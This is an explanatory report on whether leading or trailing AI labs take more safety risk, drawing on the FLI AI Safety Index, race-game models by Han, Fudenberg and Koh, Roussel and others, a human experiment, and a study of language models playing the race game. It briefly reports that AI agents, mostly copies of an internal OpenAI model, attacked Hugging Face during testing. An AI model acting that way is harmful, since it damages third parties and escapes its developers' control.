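There is some evidence that followers' models don't behave better than leaders'. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an independent tracker published in December 2026 found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, and that open-weight models did worst. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the less capable models in this comparison were also less safe.

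If followers are safer because their models are weaker, that protection won't last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which would put them at the level of July's agents in early 2027. A wave of similar incidents then would suggest that the leaders were only the first to face a danger that everyone else would face later. An absence of reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because followers may not detect or publish them.

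The incidents also don't distinguish the leader from other labs near the frontier. The largest known attack came from OpenAI's agents, while Anthropic had the top public model in November. The main model in the attack was internal, so it isn't clear which lab had the most capable system at the time.

### How the labs compare on safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The final scores are averages of the experts' grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

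eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three companies, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives those of xAI and DeepSeek.

| Company | Rank | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2 | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 7 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 9 | F | below 0.47 |

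Meta came fourth, ahead of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The top three companies also had the three highest scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November, in the same order. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between these three and the rest.

This is evidence against the idea that the leader takes the least care. It doesn't show that a lead makes a lab careful, since a rich company can afford both better models and more safety staff. Even the top grades aren't good. No company scored above a C- for existential safety, which covers preparations to prevent the most extreme disasters.

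The Index is also biased, because it relies on published material and the companies' answers to a survey. A leading lab that publishes its incidents may look safer in the Index, where openness can earn it a better grade for transparency, but more dangerous in a list of incidents. eWeek notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

The experts had no evidence from after June 3, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or what OpenAI revealed later. But they advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use, and that advice now looks well judged. The main failure in July involved a model that OpenAI was running only internally, although in a test and not in everyday work.

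The Index also has more direct evidence about competition than the incident reports do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, which resembles a race to the bottom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had retreated from earlier commitments. But he was explaining policy changes, and no one has shown that a weakened promise caused any known incident.

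### What the incidents cost

The Hugging Face attack led to what OpenAI describes as significant delays to its research. The company locked away the research model, paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, was still on hold. Yet in November OpenAI was a close second to Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index.

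Rivals didn't simply gain from the delay, either. Anthropic had to explain its own incidents, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the Hugging Face attack to argue that the whole industry should slow development.

The most direct legal threat comes from the European Union. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared voluntarily insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

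A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, which would hurt it but not threaten its survival. Stanciuc also notes that the AI Act, which grants these powers, exempts research, and that legal experts doubt whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption applies, European regulators will have little power over the stage where these accidents began.

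*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Both measures would apply to labs near the frontier, including careful ones that have had no accidents, while a developer further behind might escape them until its models improved.

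## Whether those ahead or those behind take more risk

Incident records can't easily show whether being ahead makes a developer careless, because the leading labs also have stronger models, more money and more safety staff. Games can isolate the effect of position, whether they are analyzed in theory or played by people for money. In most of these games so far, an accident ruins every developer. In the game closest to the claim about leaders, a developer that cuts corners moves faster but risks a setback that only it will suffer.

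### A race with private setbacks

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that each play Safe or Unsafe in every round. A Safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1. An Unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1 (*s* no longer stands for safety). They share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. If *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in one round:

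| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Developer plays Unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Unsafe pays 1.4 more whatever the rival does. The drawback is that a developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*. One that plays Unsafe half the time loses everything with probability *p*/2. (The full game also includes a chance that someone discovers the unsafe work, which would cost the developer that round's income.)

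Suppose the prize is so large and so close that market income hardly matters. Two Safe developers get half the prize each. Two Unsafe developers also split it, but they arrive *s* times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the length of the race, so arriving sooner counts as a gain. Both developers are then better off if both play Safe when

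1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, so *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That doesn't mean they will play Safe. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe play tends to spread if it does better against a rival that is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe. A Safe developer gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, if it avoids a setback. So Safe play spreads when

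1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*(1 + 1/2), so *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is below 33%, unsafe play is better for both developers because the extra speed outweighs the danger. If it is above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they face a dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual safety but tend to play unsafe.

When *p* is 60%, an Unsafe developer beats a Safe one but then has a 60% chance of losing everything, a risk its rival doesn't face. The fastest developer is therefore the most likely to collapse in this game, but only because Han and colleagues assume it. The more useful result is that a developer might knowingly take that risk.

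The 33% threshold depends on developers valuing an early prize more than a late one. If they cared only about how much they won, mutual safety would be better at any risk level, and the dilemma would cover risks from 0% to 67%.

The result also depends on what happens to the prize when the winner has a setback. In this game the prize disappears, so a careful follower gains nothing from the leader's collapse. If a surviving developer took the prize, Safe developers would sometimes win, and the prize would be lost less often when both developers are Unsafe. The thresholds would then be about 58% and 59%, and the dilemma would almost vanish. Real labs are probably between these cases. Customers can move to a rival after a private setback, but the rival may take months to match the failed lab's work.

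Adding developers widens the dilemma. With five, it spans 33% to 94%, because at least one is likely to play Unsafe and win.

The thresholds stay the same even if a setback also wipes out the winner's Safe rival, because a Safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose in this game. Like Gan's model, the game leaves out what the developer's staff and the public would lose, so the result doesn't show that shared disasters are no worse than private ones.

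When the prize is far away, market income matters more. With the payoffs in the table, both developers do better if they both play Unsafe when the risk is below 50%. But once the risk is above 25%, starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move tends to beat always playing Unsafe. Between 25% and 50%, developers may therefore be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks. This advice is based only on the developers' own payoffs and leaves out any harm to the public.

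### What people did when they played it

None of the strategies in that game depend on whether a developer is ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how position affects people's choices.

People recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. A Safe move took a company forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round were the same as in the table. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending with each further round, so nobody could plan for a last move. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

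A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%. Only a winner or tied winner could have a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64%. The second prediction was that people's taste for risk, measured beforehand through a choice of gambles, would predict how they played.

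The lack of any difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% is strange, because the incentives are very different. Over nine rounds, two players who always play Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect about 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and about 7 at 90%.

When the risk is 90%, a player can even do better by losing the race. Suppose A always plays Unsafe, while B plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on. B finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units. A wins but can expect only about 12, because it has a 90% chance of losing everything. A simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players who copied the most successful strategies would almost stop playing Unsafe at this level of risk, but people didn't come close to doing so.

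### How position affected the next move

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory results need more caution than tests of predictions made in advance, since some patterns appear by chance.

The clearest predictor of an Unsafe move was that the rival had just made one. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on the version of the analysis, so a player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe move by the rival. But in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent response to the rival may just be two reckless people playing each other.

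The evidence about position is weaker. A lead of one step had a coefficient of −0.30 in the full analysis that included each player's first move, and −0.24 in the one that didn't. Only the first was statistically significant, and barely (*p* = 0.048). Both coefficients apply only when both players had just played Safe. The table shows what the first analysis predicts after other moves, for a player who would have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe without the extra step.

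| Last moves | Chance of playing Unsafe with one more step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | 55% |

Players who were ahead were more cautious after both players had been careful, but not after they had just taken a risk themselves. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, though the difference wasn't significant. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

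Followers also have a reason to play Unsafe that is unrelated to fear of falling behind. Losers can't have a setback, so someone who expects to lose can earn 1.4 more units a round at no risk by playing Unsafe. A real follower, though, would still suffer if its own unsafe system destroyed its data.

### Why the winners had taken more risk

Even if being ahead makes people more careful, the winners of these races had played Unsafe more often than the losers. The gap was 16 percentage points, according to a later analysis of the same data.

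Under the rules, whoever has played Unsafe more often must be ahead, because both players make the same number of moves and each Unsafe move is worth an extra half step. We can therefore learn about behavior only from the size of the gap. In a typical race, the gap is about one and a half extra Unsafe moves, or three-quarters of a step.

Suppose A plays Unsafe in the first four rounds of a nine-round race and Safe in the other five. B plays Safe in the first four rounds, then Unsafe in three of the last five. A wins by 11 steps to 10.5. B is much more reckless than A in the last five rounds, but A has the greater accumulated risk and is the only one who can have a setback. If the maximum chance of a setback is 60%, A's chance is about 27%.

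Whether the leader or its rivals take more risk can depend on the period we look at. A leader may be careful now even though it won its lead by being careless, and the old risk may remain, for example in a model it trained without enough checks. An inspector who looked only at the leader's latest decisions would miss that risk.

The rule that the leader must have taken more risk doesn't apply to real labs, which can also get ahead because they have better researchers or more computing power. A lab's lead is evidence of past carelessness only if cutting corners was an important way to gain speed.

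### Language models in the same race

The 16-point figure comes from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models played the game. The researchers first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost the same coefficients, which confirms the calculations but doesn't test the result on new people.

They then compared 60 records of play from each of seven language models with the human records. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Winning models had played Unsafe about 20 percentage points more often than losing ones. The human gap was similar, but the rules guarantee a gap in the same direction for any kind of player.

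Position is easier to study in races with three to five players. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano played Unsafe when it was leading or tied for the lead, in the middle, or last. It played one version with no description of its company's executive and another with instructions that described an executive who liked taking risks.

| Position | No description | Risk-seeking executive |
|---|---|---|
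| Leading | 20% | 63% |
| Middle | 30% | 54% |
| Last | 33% | 50% |

When the model was given no description, it was more careful when it was ahead, as the falling-behind theory predicts. When the description was of a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues think this is probably a selection effect rather than a result of being ahead. If some copies of the model are consistently more reckless than others, those copies reach the lead by playing Unsafe and then keep playing it.

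The same effect could hide some of the caution that a lead produces in people. This may be why position had a slightly larger effect on people in the analysis that accounted for each player's first move, which is a rough sign of how reckless the player was from the start.

A model's position in the race affected its play much less than how its instructions described the executive. With no description, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time, whatever its position. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

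It isn't clear how well the language models understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues ran this test only on Qwen, and larger models may understand the game better. Still, the results are better evidence about how prompts change a language model's choices than about how the people who run AI labs would behave.

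### Why a challenger might try harder

Economists have for decades studied the related question of whether an established firm or its challenger invests more in the next invention. In a made-up example, an established firm earns 5 a year from its product. If it invents a better one, it will earn 8. If a challenger invents the better product first, the challenger will earn 4 and the established firm 2, because competition lowers prices.

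If one of the two firms is certain to get the invention immediately, the established firm gains more from being the one that gets it. It would earn 8 instead of 2, a gain of 6, compared with 4 for the challenger. Gilbert and Newbery made this argument for pre-emption in 1982. But if discovery depends on luck, both firms may go years without finding anything. The established firm still earns 5 while it waits, so the invention would add only 3 to its income. The challenger would still gain 4, so it may try harder.

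*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that, in a model with uncertain discovery, the established firm invests less than a challenger and so wins the patent less often. This gap should be wider when a breakthrough makes existing products worthless. In the example, a challenger with such a breakthrough might gain all 8, while the established firm would still add only 3. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) likewise reports that the motive for pre-emption is strongest when an invention doesn't make the old product obsolete.

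There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies, published between 1995 and 2004, in which firms that were behind tried to catch up and had a stronger incentive to innovate because they were challengers.

The firm with the best technology may not have the most sales to protect, though. Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2020) treated knowledge and market share separately in a model of manufacturers developing new products. When investment costs are equal, the firm with more knowledge should outspend the other on research only if it has a much smaller share of the existing market. By this reasoning, a lab with the best model but few customers has more reason to hurry than one that leads in both.

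These results are about effort rather than safety. They suggest that a follower may advance fastest, like lab B in the first section, so the fastest developer may not be the leader. But a challenger can try harder by buying more computers, without reducing its precautions. And the profits that would make an AI leader complacent may be small if rivals match its models within months.

### When a follower gambles

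A follower has a stronger reason to skimp on safety when waiting would almost certainly mean losing. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can deploy it now or wait until it knows how to do so more safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity, which is less than 1.

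A simplified version shows how the follower decides. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *δ*. Winning saves it *e*, while a disaster is worse than losing by only 1 − *e*. It therefore gambles if

*ew* > *δ*(1 − *e*)

If the risk of disaster is 11%, a follower with an enmity of 0.3 needs a 26% chance of winning to make the gamble worthwhile, while one with an enmity of 0.8 needs only about 3%. Even a very hostile follower does better to wait if it is so far behind that it has almost no chance, so the dangerous followers are those that are both hostile and close enough to win.

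Such a follower can become safer by catching up, because knowing more lets it deploy equally capable technology with less danger. In one of the paper's examples, the risk of disaster falls from 11% to 1%. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for public capabilities, because the follower in their model never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower can still win, and it can also cause the disaster.

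A leader facing a desperate follower may take more risk too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. This motive disappears if each state's accidents harm only that state, but the results about close and distant followers still hold.

When the states are less hostile, the follower can be the more cautious one. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful technology they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower may hold back until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader may wait as well. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous overall, because both states would start deploying technology they had been avoiding.

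Weightlifting provides some evidence from a real competition. Athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure risk-taking separately from performance. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that competitors just behind the leaders took greater risks. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, reports that risk-taking increased down to sixth place and then fell towards the bottom of the ranking. A failed lift hurts only the lifter, so this evidence is more relevant to the game by Han and colleagues than to a shared disaster.

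Models of research races disagree about what firms do when they are far behind. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower gives up unless it has some hope of jumping ahead of the leader. But *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) gives each firm a choice between a standard method of research and a "crazy" one that is less likely to work. The standard method becomes more expensive as a firm falls further behind, while the cost of the crazy one stays the same, so a follower switches to the crazy method once the gap is large enough.

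A gamble can be likely to fail but not dangerous. For example, a lab that bets on an unusual way of training models may waste its money without harming anyone. To apply these results to safety, we need to know whether the follower's gamble is likely to do damage, not just likely to fail.

### From a £2 prize to an AI lab

The experiment is weak evidence about labs for reasons beyond its small prize. Players saw their exact risk of a setback on screen, while labs don't know how likely a new model is to cause a disaster. A lab's decisions also involve a board, investors, regulators and staff who may refuse to continue. The game has no victims outside the race, so it can't show whether concern for the public would make people more careful.

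Players in the game also can't copy each other. A player who is behind can catch up only by playing Unsafe, for example while the leader plays Safe. An AI lab can copy much of what the leader has done, so it may catch up without taking more risk. But a lab that copies a capability doesn't automatically get the safety work behind it.

The tendency to match a rival's last move is the result most likely to hold for AI labs. Similar behavior is common in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some labs have publicly said that their promises to pause depend on what competitors do. But players in the experiment always knew whether their rival had played Safe, while labs see only part of what their rivals do and may respond to a rumor that another lab has shortened its testing.

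If labs behaved like the weightlifters, risk-taking would increase from first place down to about sixth and then fall. The Future of Life Institute's grades fit the first part of this pattern, since the three most capable companies rank in the same order on safety as on capability. But these companies differ in much more than their position. A better test would check whether a single lab spends less time testing its models after it loses first place. Outsiders could attempt this with release dates and the reports that labs publish about their models, though they would miss models that a lab uses only internally.

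## When a leader would choose to slow down

In most of the models so far, a developer chooses its safety or speed once and keeps it. A real leader can slow down when its systems start to look dangerous, wait to see whether its rival slows down too, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race in which two firms can react to each other in this way.

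### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability rises at that speed, so a firm that races for two years gains 2 units. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people know how to handle, given the state of safety research and how prepared institutions are. It rises at a constant rate *g*, which is less than 1 and which the firms cannot change.

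There is no hazard while the frontier, meaning the capability of whichever firm is ahead, is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above the threshold there is a hazard, which may grow with the distance between them. A pause doesn't remove this hazard until the threshold rises to the frontier, so it is a state hazard in Gan's sense. The model has no step hazard.

A firm's yearly profit is

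e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Here *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. In the example below, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5.

In the model, only the leader's position creates danger, so a follower adds none until it takes the lead, however fast it moves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the leader has more profit to lose. With a lead of 1 unit, it earns e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as much as the follower. The model is used to work out whether the leader will still run the risk.

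### Racing and pacing

A firm with the racing strategy always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- A follower races until it catches up.
- A leader on the threshold slows to speed *g* and lets the follower catch up, if this pays better than racing. A leader above the threshold may pause.
- Tied firms on the threshold move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

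Suppose the two firms are tied exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), or 0.1 a year, with no risk. If both race forever, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, or 0.2 a year, but a disaster might end them. Racing adds 0.1 a year to growth, and a hazard of 0.1 a year exactly cancels that gain. Pacing is therefore better for both firms if

effective hazard > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1

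The real hazard may rise as the firms get further above the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would lower the value of racing by the same amount. If the real hazard above the threshold is always 0.15 a year, the effective hazard is also 0.15. With a discount rate of 0.3 a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + 0.15), or 4 times.

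Pacing also becomes an equilibrium at 0.1. Each firm can threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing, and the threat works because racing would leave both worse off. But the firms might still race, because racing may be an equilibrium too.

To see why, consider a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader also races, its profit grows by 0.2 a year. If it slows to a speed of 0.5, its profit changes by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3, or −0.05 a year, because the rival's progress keeps eating into it. Slowing down now costs 0.25 a year in growth instead of 0.1. It is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which gives three regions:

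| Effective hazard per year | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but each may race because it expects the other to. Above 0.25, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, at least for a while.

Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own. If a tied firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, the rival takes over the frontier and the danger stays the same. In this respect, a lead gives a firm more freedom.

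Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. However, if the hazard rises gradually with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do. This is because a racing firm would then spend a long time close to the threshold, where the danger is low.

The firms in the model care only about profit, so harm to anyone else doesn't make them slow down. The most profitable way to cooperate also isn't always the safest. With the numbers in the example, both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

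### A longer lead can make slowing down less attractive

The table shows a leader's choice when it is on the threshold and the hazard above the threshold is 0.15 a year. The values are multiples of the leader's current yearly profit.

| Lead | Keeps racing | Slows, and both pace once they are level | Slows, but the rival races forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
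| 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

In the last column, both firms race once the follower catches up, so slowing down is a mistake for the leader, whatever its lead. If the follower will instead pace once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down only if its lead is less than about 0.9.

Slowing down uses up the lead. A follower that is 1 unit behind needs two years to catch up, and the leader's profit shrinks by about 5% a year while it waits. Its profit grows again only once the follower is level and both firms pace. A leader with a larger lead has to wait longer.

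The paper proves more generally that, against a follower using the pacing strategy, a wider gap never makes the leader more willing to pause. If the effective hazard is above 0.25, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead, but between the cutoffs a long lead can be a reason to keep racing.

A lab that plans to slow down only once its systems are clearly dangerous might find that it no longer wants to. In the example, tied firms will pause if they are less than about 0.5 units above the threshold, which is a year's worth of safety progress. If they are further above it, they would face the hazard for so long during the pause that they prefer to race forever.

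### Hidden capabilities

Labs use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice immediately when a lab speeds up. The paper adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the new capability earns no profit, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag, *L*, gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival may then race too, but it can't undo the lead. If the effective hazard is below 0.1, the firms can't pace, however short the lag is. If it is above 0.25, they can pace however long the lag is. Between those values, they can pace only if the lag is short enough.

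In the example with a hazard of 0.15, the longest lag that still permits pacing is about 1.8 years. This limit rises to 4.6 years at a hazard of 0.2 and falls to about four months at 0.11, so secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is doubtful, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model. Counting that danger might make secret racing less attractive, because a firm would take the risk before it earned the profit.

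The result seems to contradict the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Teams in that model use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Firms in this paper's model can also use it to check that a rival is still pacing, and can retaliate if it isn't. The paper suggests that outside evaluators such as METR could make these checks easier by reporting on a lab's internal progress. Rivals would have to see the findings, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report on the company.

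### If a firm that stops can't restart

A firm that pauses in this model can start again at any time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion paper, studies what happens if stopping is permanent, for example because a lab that disbands its research teams can't easily rebuild them. The hazard in that paper's model comes only from developing AI further, so it disappears once both firms stop. Each firm keeps the technology it already has.

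The paper begins with a public example of the problem from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race always ends, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will see this and stop too. But that moment may come late. With the same profits as before and a hazard that rises with capability, each firm continues until the hazard reaches *α*, or 0.5 a year, which is about a 39% chance of disaster in each further year. If the firms could choose a stopping point together, they would stop at a hazard of *α* − *β*, or 0.2 a year. They continue past that point because each gains at the other's expense.

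If news of a stop arrives slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on. Each may therefore wait for the other, and in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped isn't always an improvement. A firm then loses less by stopping first, but it also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When the firms aren't sure that their rival is rational, shortening the detection delay can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and shortening it further can restore that equilibrium. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

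A leader is more trapped here than in the pacing model, because it can't test its rival's intentions with a short pause.

### A leader that can pause and still win

A lead has the opposite effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

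*Δ* is the leader's lead in capability, and *σ* is technological uncertainty, which makes a small lead less decisive. Disaster is possible only if a racing state wins, and its chance is then 15%. But a state that pauses while the other races loses the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability.

Suppose *Δ* and *σ* are both 0.1. The leader has a 73% chance of winning if both states race. If it pauses alone, its lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.05, and its chance falls to 38%. The risk of disaster also falls, from 15% to about 9%, because only a win by the follower, now a 62% chance, carries a risk of disaster.

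Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on *C*, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. If the winner takes everything, the leader should pause alone only if *C* is above 4.3. The table gives the results for other leads, all with *σ* at 0.1.

| Lead | Leader's chance if both race | Leader's chance if it pauses alone | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower races even if the leader pauses |
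|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | *C* above 8.9 | *C* below 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | *C* above 4.3 | *C* below 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | *C* above 1.4 | *C* below 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | Any *C* | *C* below 3.9 |

The paper calls its four possible outcomes "worlds". With a lead of 0.1, both states race if *C* is below 2.8, which is the world of Preemption. Between 2.8 and 4.3 is the world of Trust, where both pause or both race depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 4.3 is Safe Harmony, where both pause.

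In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races. This requires *C* to be high enough for the leader to pause but low enough for the follower to race. No value of *C* meets both conditions at a lead of 0.1. Some values do once the lead is above about 0.13, and at a lead of 0.2, any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 does.

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The leader loses less by pausing because it will probably win anyway. The follower has almost no chance unless it races, so only the risk of a very severe disaster can deter it.

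Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize for winning both lower the cutoffs for slowing down. With a lead of 0.1, doubling *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the leader's cutoff from 4.3 to 1.4 and the follower's from 2.8 to 1.2. If *σ* stays at 0.1 but the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the leader's cutoff falls to 2.7 and the follower's to 1.7.

The two models give different results for long leads, mainly because only one of them has a finish line. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses gives up a fixed amount of capability, so a state with a big enough lead can pause and still win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody ever wins. A lead brings extra profit every year, and slowing down gives the follower time to catch up. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line, the second model fits commercial labs better. The first better fits a government that expects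 superintelligence to settle the contest permanently.

The model of states assumes that a losing state stops developing superintelligence, although in reality it might continue and cause a disaster later. The choice in the model is also all or nothing, so a leader can't keep going with somewhat more care.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a disaster as worse than they used to, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite the AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is some evidence that concern has grown, but we can't tell from it whether *C* is above 1 or above 4 for the people who would decide.

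### When one careful country can't reduce the risk

A leader has a reason to pause alone only if doing so lowers the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that pausing alone doesn't. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, even if the country that kept to the baseline develops AGI first.

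Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 1.6. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, each country prefers the baseline strategy as long as the other also chooses it.

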